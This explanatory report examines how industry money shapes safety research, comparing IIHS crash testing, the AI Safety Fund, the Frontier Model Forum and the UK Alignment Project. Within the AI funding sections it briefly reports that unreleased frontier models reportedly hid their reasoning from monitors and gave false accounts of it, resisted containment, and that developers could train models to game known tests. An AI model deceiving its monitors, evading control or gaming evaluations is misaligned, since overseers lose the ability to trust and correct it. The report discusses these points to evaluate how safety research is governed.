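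IIHS launched a passenger-side test in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top safety award for 2018. Ten of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good rating, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Carmakers could have been preparing since 2016, when IIHS announced it was considering the test.

IIHS also let carmakers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests if the model already had a good driver-side rating, so that it could rate more cars than it had time to test itself. IIHS (2017) said it would run occasional audit tests to check these submissions. Carmakers therefore help produce the evidence even though they don't fund the programme, and the reliability of their results depends on the audits.

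### Did the tests save lives?

When the small-overlap test began, about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one. By 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides. Carmakers may only have learned to pass the test, so IIHS also studied real crashes between 2012 and 2020. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor, and drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely.

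The 12% figure covers all frontal crashes, because federal records don't identify small-overlap ones. The benefit is probably larger in the crashes the test imitates.

Schumacher and colleagues went further and estimated how many lives each test had saved. Their formula is:

Lives saved in a year = D × E × (G₁ − G₀) / (1 − E × G₁)

D is the number of deaths that year, E is the reduction in the death rate associated with a good rating, and G₀ and G₁ are the shares of rated vehicles on the road that had good ratings at the start and in that year. With 1,000 deaths, a 20% reduction, and a rise in the share of good ratings from 10% to 90%, the tests would have saved about 195 lives.

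| Test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Front, 40% overlap | 1995 | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Front, small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |
| Front, small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 |

The newer tests have had less time to work, and they address smaller problems that the older tests left unsolved.

These estimates are probably too high for the driver-side small-overlap test. Schumacher and colleagues calculated that a good rating reduced the death rate by 20% for people wearing seat belts and 25% for people who weren't. They compared good cars with all the others, including acceptable ones, so the difference should have been smaller than the 12% gap the earlier study found between good and poor cars. One likely reason it was larger is that they counted deaths per registered vehicle, while the earlier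 study counted deaths per crash. Newer cars often have automatic brakes and other features that prevent crashes, and counting per vehicle could attribute the effect of those features to the crash rating. With a 12% reduction, the estimate of 3,592 lives would fall by roughly half.

The formula also assumes that without IIHS the share of good cars would never have risen. Schumacher and colleagues tried to allow for government standards by limiting the comparison to cars with certain features, such as side airbags, once the relevant rules had come out. But carmakers might have strengthened their cars anyway, for other customers or other countries' tests. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was more cautious in its 2024 study of lives saved. It attributed a number of lives to testing only for the early years of its own programme, and gave no figure for IIHS's tests.

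### Where insurers and the public want different things

A car insurer's costs are a poor measure of harm. A policy limits how much the insurer pays for a death, but the insurer may have to pay for thousands of dented bumpers in full. A design change that prevented 10,000 dents costing $2,000 each would save insurers $20 million. A change that prevented 20 deaths would save them only $2 million if they would have paid $100,000 per death. But the US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.7 million in 2024, so the second change would be worth $274 million to society.

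From 1992 to 2010, IIHS ran low-speed crash tests to see how expensive the damage was to repair. It then stopped those tests but kept adding new ones aimed at preventing deaths. This is decent evidence that insurers had not narrowed its agenda to their own costs. If they had, IIHS would probably have put repair bills ahead of deaths.

IIHS tells prospective members that the reports from its old low-speed tests are especially helpful when someone claims injuries that don't seem to match the damage to the car. Catching fraud keeps premiums down for everyone, but the reports could also help an insurer question a claim from someone with a real neck injury and a barely scratched bumper.

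Traffic tickets create another difference, because an insurer may raise a driver's premium after a ticket. Stricter enforcement can therefore bring insurers money even if it doesn't prevent any crashes. Insurers would reply that drivers with tickets crash more often and the higher premium only covers the extra risk. Critics of IIHS have been more suspicious of the insurers' motives, especially about red-light cameras.

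### The red-light camera dispute

IIHS has encouraged cities to install red-light cameras and has published some of the best-known research in their favour. In a 2002 study of Oxnard, California, its researchers found that injury crashes at intersections with traffic lights fell by 29% after the city introduced cameras. Only a few of those intersections had cameras, and IIHS argued that drivers had become more careful across the city.

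In 2008, Barbara Langland-Orban, Etienne Pracht and John Large of the University of South Florida published a critique in the *Florida Public Health Review*. They argued that the more rigorous studies showed that cameras increase crashes and injuries, because drivers brake suddenly and the car behind hits them. They considered the Oxnard study badly flawed and pointed out that insurers could profit from cameras by charging ticketed drivers more.

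IIHS stood by its research. It responds to this kind of criticism mainly by arguing that simply counting crashes is misleading, because the side-on crashes that cameras prevent are much more dangerous than the rear-end crashes they may cause.

IIHS later compared large cities with and without cameras. Between 1992–96 and 2004–08, the rate of fatal red-light-running crashes per resident fell 35% in 14 cities that had introduced cameras and 14% in 48 cities that had not. The camera cities' rate was therefore about 24% lower than if it had followed the trend in the other cities. The Florida researchers responded that the camera cities still had the higher death rate in the later period. This objection is weak on its own, because cities with the worst problem are the most likely to install cameras. But cities that start with unusually high rates may also improve more than others even without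 cameras, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are.

Research by people without ties to insurers partly supports both sides. A 2005 study for the Federal Highway Administration found that cameras reduced right-angle crashes by about 25% and increased rear-end crashes by about 15%. After allowing for severity, the researchers found a modest overall benefit. Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher studied Houston, where voters had the cameras removed, and found no evidence that the cameras had reduced the total number of crashes or injuries.

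IIHS was probably right that side-on crashes deserve more weight, but its estimates are at the optimistic end of the research. This doesn't show that insurers influenced the studies, since a researcher who has spent years recommending cameras might overrate them without considering premiums. Preventing insurers from profiting from the cameras is a simple way to address the suspicion about money. Florida's 2010 law authorising red-light cameras statewide barred insurers from using camera violations to set premiums.

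### Research and advocacy together

Unlike HEI, which takes no policy positions, IIHS campaigns openly for the policies it thinks its research supports. In June 2025 its president told a congressional subcommittee that NHTSA was "failing to meet the moment". He complained that the regulator had not answered IIHS's 2013 and 2023 petitions to require antilock brakes on motorcycles (Harkey, 2025). IIHS had found that motorcycles with optional antilock brakes had a 22% lower rate of fatal crashes than the same models without them.

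IIHS says it does not lobby, and it reported no lobbying on its 2020 tax return. US tax law defines lobbying mainly as trying to influence legislation, so asking a regulator for a new rule doesn't count, though most people would call that campaigning.

IIHS can make recommendations more easily than HEI because its funders mostly have similar interests. Carmakers may resent those recommendations, but they can't cut IIHS's budget in response.

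Advocacy has also made IIHS's research more useful. When NHTSA was slow to update its rules on the rear guards that stop cars from sliding under lorries, IIHS ran its own tests and created an award for good guards. Harkey said that 1% of trailers sold in the US met the award's criteria in 2015, and that more than two thirds do now. But advocacy also means that IIHS often judges policies it has already promoted, as it did with red-light cameras. Its findings are most convincing when other people can check them, or when they go against what it might have hoped for, as with the phone bans.

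### Could insurers do the same for AI?

In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang argue that insurers could do for AI what they did for cars. They propose that insurers support safety standards and audits, and charge lower premiums to companies that meet the standards. Their company sells AI insurance and certification, so they would benefit if the idea caught on.

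The IIHS model relies on insurers having to pay for the harm that safety research could prevent. Almost every US state requires drivers to have liability insurance, but AI developers generally don't have to insure against the harm their systems cause, and the largest could cover many losses themselves. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. An insurer that excludes AI has little reason to fund research on making it safer.

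Insurers also need many similar losses to learn from. Businesses that use AI may well provide these through everyday failures, such as a customer service system that promises refunds by mistake or an AI agent that deletes a client's files. A pooled database of such claims could be very useful, and no one currently has an equivalent of HLDI's records for AI. Insurers would learn much less from it about a catastrophe that has never happened.

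Even an insurer that understood the risk of catastrophe would have too little incentive to prevent it, because its losses stop at the policy limit. Consider a developer with $500 million of cover and a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage. A safety measure that halved this chance would save the insurer an average of $2.5 million a year, and society $250 million. If the measure cost $10 million a year, the insurer would lose money by funding it, even though the benefit to society would be 25 times the cost.

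An insurer's independence also depends on who its customers are. Car insurers sell mainly to drivers, so they don't lose business when IIHS gives a carmaker a poor rating. An insurer that sold cover to a few large AI developers might hesitate to fund research that embarrassed them. Insurers of the many businesses that use AI would be better funders, because they would bear some of the losses without depending on the developers for premiums.

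Finally, testers need to examine the product people use. IIHS can crash an ordinary production car, and other cars of that model will be nearly identical. An AI developer can change a model after a test, and may use its most powerful models internally without selling them. Developers could also train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in general, much as carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS was crashing. An AI testing body would need access to models before and after release, and would have to keep changing its tests.

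An insurer-funded body therefore looks promising for common, insurable failures in businesses that use AI, but a poor choice for research on catastrophic risks. Even for common failures, it might take a long time to become useful. IIHS published its first crash-test ratings in 1995, 36 years after insurers founded it.

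## Putting grants in outside hands: the AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) started with a safeguard that neither HEI nor IIHS uses. The AI companies that helped pay for the fund put an outside administrator, the Meridian Institute, in charge of the grants. Meridian ran out of money in 2025, while applicants were waiting to hear about the second round, and the companies' association took over. The limits on what grantees could study were set before then, when the fund was more independent.

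### The original design

Four AI companies and four philanthropic donors announced the fund in October 2023. The companies' association, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), wrote in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* that the fund would mainly pay for new ways to evaluate AI models and "red team" them, which means probing them for harmful capabilities. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The FMF called the fund an important part of keeping that promise.

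The FMF's announcements give one combined figure for all eight donors, so readers can't tell how much came from AI developers. A fund that gets 90% of its money from these companies has much more reason to avoid upsetting them than one that gets 30%.

Meridian, a US non-profit consultancy that brought people together to work on problems such as climate change, food and public health, had no AI product to defend. Under this kind of arrangement, the companies pay in advance, and the administrator collects proposals, has experts score them and pays the winners. A company that dislikes one grantee's results can't cancel that grant. It can refuse to pay into the fund again, but that would hurt every future applicant. This should make industrial selection harder, because no company can renew funding only for the laboratories that find nothing wrong.

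An administrator that wants the funders to hire it again may still avoid awards that would annoy them, even if nobody asks it to. Meridian also planned to work closely with the industry. A copy of its launch notice on Granted AI, a website that lists grants, describes a partnership with the FMF that would draw on the expertise of the FMF's member companies.

An advisory committee was to support Meridian's work. The FMF said the committee would consist of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. It did not say how many seats the companies would have or whether the committee would see individual proposals. HEI also lets its funders' employees sit on some advisory committees, but only those with no role in selecting studies.

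### A promise to critics

In its call for cybersecurity research, *RFP* (2024), the AI Safety Fund told applicants that it was independent of its funders and that critical views of them "will not preclude" a proposal from winning a grant. The other two calls in that round contained the same promise.

This is better than saying nothing, because a rejected critic could cite it in a complaint. But "preclude" means to rule out, and a reviewer could mark a critic down slightly without ruling them out. If 20 proposals deserved money and the fund could afford 11, a small deduction could move a critic's proposal from 11th place to 12th, leaving it without a grant.

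The promise also concerns applicants' opinions of the funders before they start work. It does not cover a grantee whose results embarrass OpenAI and who then applies for a second grant, which is probably the bigger worry for someone planning a career in the field.

Applicants also had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement. The calls link to both documents but do not describe their terms. Such a policy should cover reviewers as well as applicants. For example, it should specify whether an expert from Google must leave the room when the committee discusses a study of Google's models. The agreement should specify whether any funder can see a paper before publication and whether anyone can delay its release.

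### Two rounds of grants

Meridian invited researchers to the first round of grants, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in April 2024. Twelve recipients shared $4 million. They worked on ways to test AI for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to help with biological weapons, and to detect deceptive behaviour.

Inviting applicants is quick, and few groups may have had the necessary skills in 2024. But whoever decides whom to invite has already done much of the selecting. Researchers who aren't invited have no rejected proposal to compare with the funded ones.

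The round produced some useful work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* describes a test, by the research group SecureBio, of whether AI models can help people solve practical problems in virus experiments. The test has 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, and SecureBio has made it available to companies, regulators and academics. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help someone misuse bacteria.

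Meridian published open calls for the second round in November and December 2024. More than 100 proposals came in, and 11 won grants totaling just over $5.2 million, an average of about $473,000. The winners included four universities, along with research groups such as Apollo Research and FAR.AI.

SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won grants in this round too. Funding them again was reasonable if their earlier work was good. But repeated grants can make a field depend on a funder's taste, so it matters who decides on them.

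The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, which is less than any of the totals the FMF has given. It calls the AISF a "$10 million+" initiative on the fund's own page and a "$12 million" one in its annual report. In the report's opening letter, the FMF says it "allocated more than $10m" through its partnership with the fund. The difference is roughly $0.8 million to $2.8 million. Some of it could be administrative costs, since Meridian was presumably paid for its work. The FMF may also be counting money it has set aside but not yet awarded.

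### A new manager in the middle of a round

Meridian collapsed between the deadline for the second round and the awards:

- **20 and 31 January 2025:** proposals are due.
- **12 May 2025:** Meridian announces that it will close.
- **November 2025:** the FMF, now managing the fund, awards the grants.
- **11 December 2025:** the FMF publishes the names of the winners.

The FMF says Meridian announced its closure in June, but the notice from the Meridian Institute (2025) is dated 12 May. Meridian blamed a shrinking flow of new work and difficult conditions for US non-profits generally, and its board chair said "we're out of runway". Meridian laid off most of its staff and planned to finish closing by the end of September.

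Meridian failed for ordinary financial reasons, most of them unrelated to AI. Nothing suggests that the AI companies pushed it out or objected to its choices. But the fund's independence depended on a contractor that could fail if it lost its other work.

The AISF passed to the FMF, although the obvious remedy would have been another outside administrator. Meridian said it was looking into transferring some of its projects to other organisations. A university, a foundation or one of the philanthropic donors might have taken over the fund, though a new administrator would have needed time to learn the job and would have wanted payment. The fund could also have had a rule from the start that any successor must be independent of the companies.

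About ten months passed between the deadlines and the awards, nearly as long as the projects could last. Because of this delay, researchers who had designed a study around the best models of January 2025 would start it when newer models were in use.

### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and trade associations, not charities. The FMF says in *Our mission* that its members fund it through fees and oversee it through a board of their representatives, and that it does not lobby.

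The annual report lists six board members, who work for Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of them work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Amazon and Meta now have seats on the board of the organisation that manages the AISF although they did not help to found the fund, while the philanthropic donors, who did, have no seats.

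IIHS's funders also fill almost all of its board, but they don't make the cars it crash-tests, whereas the FMF's members make the models that AISF grantees test. The vehicle makers that fund HEI also make the products it studies, but HEI keeps their employees off its board.

The FMF also depends on its members to survive. Its operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, less than the AISF awarded in its second round. If the six companies on the board paid equal fees, each would provide about a sixth of the FMF's income. An FMF employee who recommended a grant that two of them strongly opposed would risk the FMF's budget as well as the fund's.

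This doesn't show that the board votes on grants. The FMF may have given the decisions to outside scientists and told its members nothing until the awards were final. The FMF is also right to call the researchers it funds independent, since they work for universities and other separate organisations, but that doesn't make whoever picks them independent.

### Who chose the second-round winners

The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the grantees and their projects, and says they were selected from more than 100 proposals "through a rigorous review process". It does not name the reviewers or say who made the final decision or whether employees of the companies took part.

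The most innocent possibility is that experts working for Meridian had ranked the proposals before it closed, and that the FMF followed their ranking. Meridian had had the proposals for more than three months by then, and it seems to have planned for technical review, since the headers of two of the three calls still include part of the title of a May 2024 draft of the terms of reference for it. But the FMF might equally have started again with its own reviewers, or chosen from Meridian's shortlist. The AI Safety Fund told applicants only that the FMF would announce the results.

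The second round's independence depends on who made the choice. If Meridian's experts did, the round was about as independent as its applicants had expected. If FMF staff did, the developers' association judged ideas that more than 100 researchers had sent to an independent administrator.

The list of winners is somewhat reassuring because it includes projects whose results could embarrass a developer. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals of their own. FAR.AI is measuring the gap between the safety of large language models and what an attacker can get out of them. A team at the University of Illinois is testing how dangerous AI agents become in cyberattacks when they can operate a computer. But these projects could also help developers fix their products, so companies might well choose to fund them. The list also leaves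 out the rejected proposals and the reasons they were rejected.

The FMF could clear up much of this with little effort. Now that the awards are over, it could publish the reviewers' names, the date of the final ranking, and how many times someone stepped aside because of a conflict of interest.

### The case for being close to developers

The AISF presented the move as an advantage. It told applicants that the FMF had a "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and could align research spending with new safety priorities.

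This argument is serious because developers often know about a problem first. In March 2025 the FMF's members agreed to share information with each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. If several companies noticed the same new way of getting round their safeguards, the FMF could direct a grant to research on it months before outside researchers heard of it. Companies might also be more likely to use the results of a study they helped plan. HEI's experience supports this up to a point, since its outside reviewers complained that its research was too remote from its funders' needs.

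But a fund that takes its priorities from developers will also adopt their preferences about what not to study. A company can report a weakness that it wants help with and keep quiet about one that would delay a profitable release. The AISF could have borrowed from HEI by letting the FMF suggest topics while an outside body chose the projects. The argument for staying close to developers is mostly that it helps a fund choose good questions, which is little reason to let an industry association choose the grant recipients as well.

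### What the calls ruled out

Much of the steering in any grant programme happens before researchers submit proposals. The three calls in the AISF's second round set limits on subject, time, money and the kind of AI model researchers could study. Two of them were the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and its *RFP* (2024) on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

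| Call | Largest budget | Longest project | What projects had to focus on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $600,000 | 1 year | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools |
| Cybersecurity | $600,000 | 1 year | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
| AI agents | $500,000 | 1 year | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

The calls were broad. The biosecurity call covered tests of whether models could help someone get hold of a dangerous virus, and methods for removing hazardous knowledge from a model. The call on agents covered unexpected behaviour, human oversight and ways to label AI-generated images and video. Each call was also open to other relevant ideas in its field. Biological and cyber threats are among the FMF's priorities, but many people with no tie to the companies worry about them too, so the overlap is weak evidence that the companies set the topics.

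The calls were limited to technical research. A researcher who thought OpenAI was reckless could win money to test its agents. But a proposal to check whether OpenAI had kept its published safety promises, or to study whether competition makes companies shorten their safety tests, would have been hard to fit within the calls. The promise to critics does little to help such proposals, because the scope of the call excludes them before anyone considers the applicant's opinions.

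The one-year limit has an advantage in a fast-moving field, where a three-year study could describe models that nobody uses any more. But a year is too short to follow people who rely on an AI system for a long time, or to train a doctoral student. The limit also sends researchers back to their funders sooner, so a scientist whose result is awkward for them may be writing the next application at the same time as the paper.

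### How a budget cap can affect a result

In its funding calls, the AISF asked for "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without help from an AI model. These studies are expensive because they need many participants.

Suppose 10% of people can complete a dangerous laboratory task unaided and 20% can with a model's help, so the model doubles the risk. Suppose also that each participant costs $3,000 to recruit, pay and supervise. The table shows the approximate chance that a study will detect the difference at the usual 0.05 significance threshold.

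| People in each group | Cost of participants | Chance of detecting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $300,000 | 29% |
| 100 | $600,000 | 51% |
| 200 | $1,200,000 | 80% |

Researchers generally aim for at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. On these invented numbers, the largest budget the AISF allowed would give them about a 50% chance, even if they spent all of it on participants. If a model doubled the risk, about half of such studies would find no significant effect, and a company could truthfully quote those results.

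There is no reason to think anyone chose the caps for this purpose. With about $10 million, the AISF had to keep its grants small or make very few of them. But a funder with no influence over method or publication can still affect results through the budget alone. A careful fund would ask reviewers whether a study was large enough to detect the harm being studied, and would pay for one large study rather than three weak ones.

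### The rule about deployed models

When the FMF announced the first round, it said it would fund "only" projects on deployed versions of the most capable models. The cybersecurity and agent calls had a similar rule. The biosecurity call also allowed work on applications and on specialised tools for designing biological molecules.

There were sensible reasons for the rule in 2024. Outsiders could get access to deployed models, other scientists could repeat their tests, and the results concerned products that people were using. A grant to study a model that its developer wouldn't let the researcher use would have wasted money.

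The gap between released and unreleased models now makes the rule look much worse. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

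Mills's sources are anonymous, but the companies did not dispute the main point in their responses. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it is responsible for how it uses its own models.

A rule that limits research to deployed models therefore excludes the models that most worry their developers. Findings about deployed models may also not apply to the excluded ones. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a false account of it. A monitor that catches a weaker, public model scheming might miss a stronger model that is better at hiding it.

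People in the field are also debating whether companies should stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. If that happened, a fund limited to deployed models would support research on models that fell further behind the companies' best every month. It would miss the largest risks even if every grant went to an excellent, independent-minded scientist and every paper was published uncensored.

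### Who controls access to the models

Removing the rule would not solve the problem, because a grant can pay a researcher's salary without giving them access to a company's model. IIHS can test an ordinary production car without its maker's approval, but a scientist who studies a developer's private model needs the developer's cooperation, which the developer can withhold at several points.

Most outside researchers use a model over the internet, through an account governed by the developer's terms. The developer can suspend anyone who appears to be trying to make the model do harm, which is what researchers do in a red-teaming study. They therefore need permission in advance, and the developer decides who gets it.

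Safeguards also complicate outside testing, because a public model may refuse questions about viruses that it could answer. Suppose a model could answer 200 of SecureBio's 322 questions correctly, but its safeguards blocked half of those answers. An outside tester would count 100. That score fairly measures what an ordinary user could get from the model, but it badly understates what someone who stole the model and removed the safeguards could get. To measure that, the tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, which only the developer can supply.

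Researchers may also need to see a model's full reasoning, or to keep using the same version until they finish. If a developer updates the model halfway through a study, the results from before and after the update may not be comparable. Other scientists can't repeat the work if the old version is no longer available.

A developer could use any of these powers to favour friendly researchers without giving a reason. Security is a real concern with dangerous models, so outsiders would struggle to tell caution from self-protection. HEI's energy researchers face a milder form of this problem when oil companies decide which sites they can monitor.

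The Six Cities reanalysis, in which a team chosen by HEI studied Harvard's confidential data, suggests a better approach. AI companies could similarly promise, in advance, access to unreleased models to whichever researchers an outside body picks, with the same security rules for every researcher. A company would then have to refuse everyone to keep out one critic, and people would notice.

Companies can also hire outsiders to audit them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could examine unreleased models if their contracts allow it, which would give them a large advantage over AISF grantees. But each company would hire its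 own auditor, with no fund or administrator in between, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the UK government launched the Alignment Project, a fund that AI companies help pay for but do not manage. It supports research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control and making them behave as people intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs the fund.

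The project started with £15 million and grew as more funders joined. By the end of the first round it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the supporters, along with Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropic organisations. Computer Weekly quotes OpenAI as saying that the project complements its own alignment work and strengthens research elsewhere.

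More than 800 applications arrived, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of about £450,000.

| | AI Safety Fund, second round | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Meridian, then the FMF | AISI |
| Applications | More than 100 | More than 800 |
| Projects funded | 11 | 60 |
| Total awarded | $5.2 million | £27 million |
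| Usual maximum grant | $500,000 or $600,000 | £1 million |
| Project length | Up to 1 year | Usually 6 to 24 months |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much more than the FMF about how selection works. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two stages. Applicants first send a short outline, which AISI judges on its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on whether the team can deliver. Each shortlisted team then spends about four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert AISI assigns. A panel independent of the sponsors assesses the final version, a separation similar to the one between HEI's two committees.

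The guidance then makes a large exception by letting each funder "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The final decisions take these reviews into account, so on paper Anthropic or OpenAI can have a say in individual awards, which HEI never gives its carmakers. The guidance doesn't require funders to publish their criteria or explain their scores.

How much this matters depends on how the money is divided, which the guidance leaves open. If the funders' scores are averaged, a company could lower the score of a proposal it disliked. If each funder chooses which projects to support with its own money, a company could refuse to fund a proposal but couldn't stop others from funding it. The second arrangement would be safer. OpenAI provided about a fifth of the money, so a proposal it rejected could still compete for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *The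 Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) is slight evidence of this arrangement, because it recommends four to six months for projects AISI funds directly and up to two years for projects in general.

The project also has an adviser with ties to industry. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, on the expert advisory board with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. The original guidance did not list OpenAI as a funder, but OpenAI later contributed, so Kolter has ties to a company that both funds the project and makes products the research concerns. The project should disclose whether he takes any part in decisions on grants, although one adviser among several is unlikely to decide much and a board with nobody from industry might lack useful knowledge.

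### What a government manager adds

Unlike the FMF, AISI doesn't depend on AI companies' fees to exist. If OpenAI and Anthropic both left the two bodies' work, the Alignment Project would shrink but could continue, while the FMF would lose two of its founders and perhaps a third of its income.

The project is a little like HEI in that it mixes public and company money, but AISI is not a regulator, and its government's interests are not consistently opposed to the companies'. When it announced the project, the UK government stressed that Britain is home to leading AI companies and that the technology could bring skilled jobs. If it hopes those companies will invest, it may be reluctant to offend them.

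Government management also puts pressure on grantees. AISI normally pays them monthly, after they have done the work and reported on their progress. This protects taxpayers, but it lets AISI stop paying partway through a project and leaves small organisations short of cash. A new research group with three employees usually can't wait for its money as easily as a university can.

The largest potential advantage is access to models. AISI says its own staff have "priority access to top models", but it does not promise to share that access with grantees, who are offered money, computing credits and advice from its experts. Some of the computing support comes from Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so grantees may depend on a developer even when a government awards the grant. If AISI could bring a few grantees into its own secure facilities to work on unreleased models, it would offer something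 the AISF never has.

### Both funds in late 2026

Neither fund appears to be running a large open competition. The UK AI Security Institute had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August it had said that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

In the same month, the Frontier Model Forum still listed only two rounds of AISF grants. It said the remaining money would go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety. At the average size of a second-round grant, that money would pay for one to five more projects, before administrative costs. Narrow projects may be the best use of so small a sum, but they leave researchers less room to propose questions the FMF hasn't thought of. The FMF has not said who will define the obstacles.

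At least one AISF donor also makes grants on its own. According to Granted AI, Schmidt Sciences opened a programme on the safety of systems in which many AI agents interact, with grants of up to $1 million and a deadline in August 2026. The largest grants would be about twice the average AISF award in the second round.

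## Making the money hard to withdraw

A funder that can stop paying can influence research without giving instructions. Staff know roughly what the funder likes, and their jobs depend on its next payment, so they may drop an awkward study before anyone outside hears of it. Review committees and outside administrators don't prevent this, because the organisations that run them need money too. One remedy is to make the money hard to withdraw, through a contract, an endowment or a law.

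### How the risk of losing money affects choices

Suppose a company gives a research body $10 million a year, and the director is considering a $500,000 study of one of the company's ingredients. The study has a 40% chance of finding harm, and if it does, there is a 25% chance that the company will stop paying. The study therefore has a 10% chance of ending the company's funding, which is an expected loss of $1 million in the first year alone, twice the cost of the study. A director who picks a topic less likely to upset the company may sincerely consider this good management.

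If the company had paid ten years of funding up front, angering it would cost the body nothing until the money ran low. A long promise doesn't give the same protection if the company can cancel it. With eight years and $80 million still to come, the same 10% chance of losing it means an expected loss of $8 million.

| Arrangement | Who can stop the money | When | What stopping costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
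| Annual gift | The company | Every year | Perhaps some bad publicity |
| Multi-year pledge | The company | At renewal, or earlier if the contract allows | Publicity, and a legal claim if the contract is strict |
| Endowment | No outside funder | Never, once the company has paid | Not applicable |
| Levy | The government or parliament | When it changes the law or the spending plan | A political argument |

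HEI's five-year renewals make its funding a kind of multi-year pledge. The AISF is a one-off pool, so its donors' main remaining power is to decide whether to refill it.

Endowments give the best protection against withdrawal, but they are expensive. A body that wants to spend $10 million a year indefinitely, and can safely draw 4% of its savings each year, needs $250 million at the start. Few companies will pay 25 years' worth of gifts at once. An endowment also preserves its founder's choices, including the body's purpose and often its first board.

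### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI), which makes Marlboro cigarettes, pledged about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new non-profit called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. PMI was the only donor (Meyer, *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*, 2017). The foundation's president, Derek Yach, had worked on the global tobacco treaty at the World Health Organization. The foundation expected other donors to join and said its grant terms and bylaws kept PMI out of its governance (Tobacco Reporter, *Foundation commits to end smoking*, 2017).

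PMI had to keep paying for the full twelve years only if the foundation worked "exclusively in accordance with" its stated purpose and did not change it. *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, a page on Tobacco Tactics, the University of Bath's website that tracks the tobacco industry, lists these terms. Much of the purpose concerned "tobacco harm reduction", which in practice means moving smokers to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes and heated tobacco, which PMI sells.

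If the foundation had decided that it could save more lives by stopping teenagers from starting to smoke, it could have made that its purpose only by giving up whatever PMI had not yet paid. The McCabe Centre, an Australian legal group that works on cancer prevention, said such a change could cost up to $960 million, the whole pledge. Two thirds of the directors would also have had to agree, and Yach had chosen the first board. PMI did not need to object to any particular study to keep the foundation on the agreed subject, because under the agreement the foundation could not afford to leave it.

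Yach said the foundation's safeguards gave the tobacco industry "zero influence" over its agenda or research. In *Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'*, Van der Eijk, Bero and Malone checked claims like this against the foundation's governing documents. They found that directors could waive conflicts of interest by majority vote, and that no rule explicitly barred people with tobacco ties from the board. They also pointed out that Yach had planned the foundation privately with PMI and had to stay on good terms with the company to keep the money coming. Their analysis shows that the rules would not have stopped Yach from changing a decision to please PMI, though it can't show whether he ever did.

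### How the pledge shrank

PMI paid the full $80 million in each of the first two years, and then much less.

| Year | PMI's payment |
|---|---|
| 2018 | $80 million |
| 2019 | $80 million |
| 2020 | $45 million |
| 2021 | $40 million |
| 2022 | $17.5 million |
| 2023 | $17.5 million, plus a final $122.5 million |

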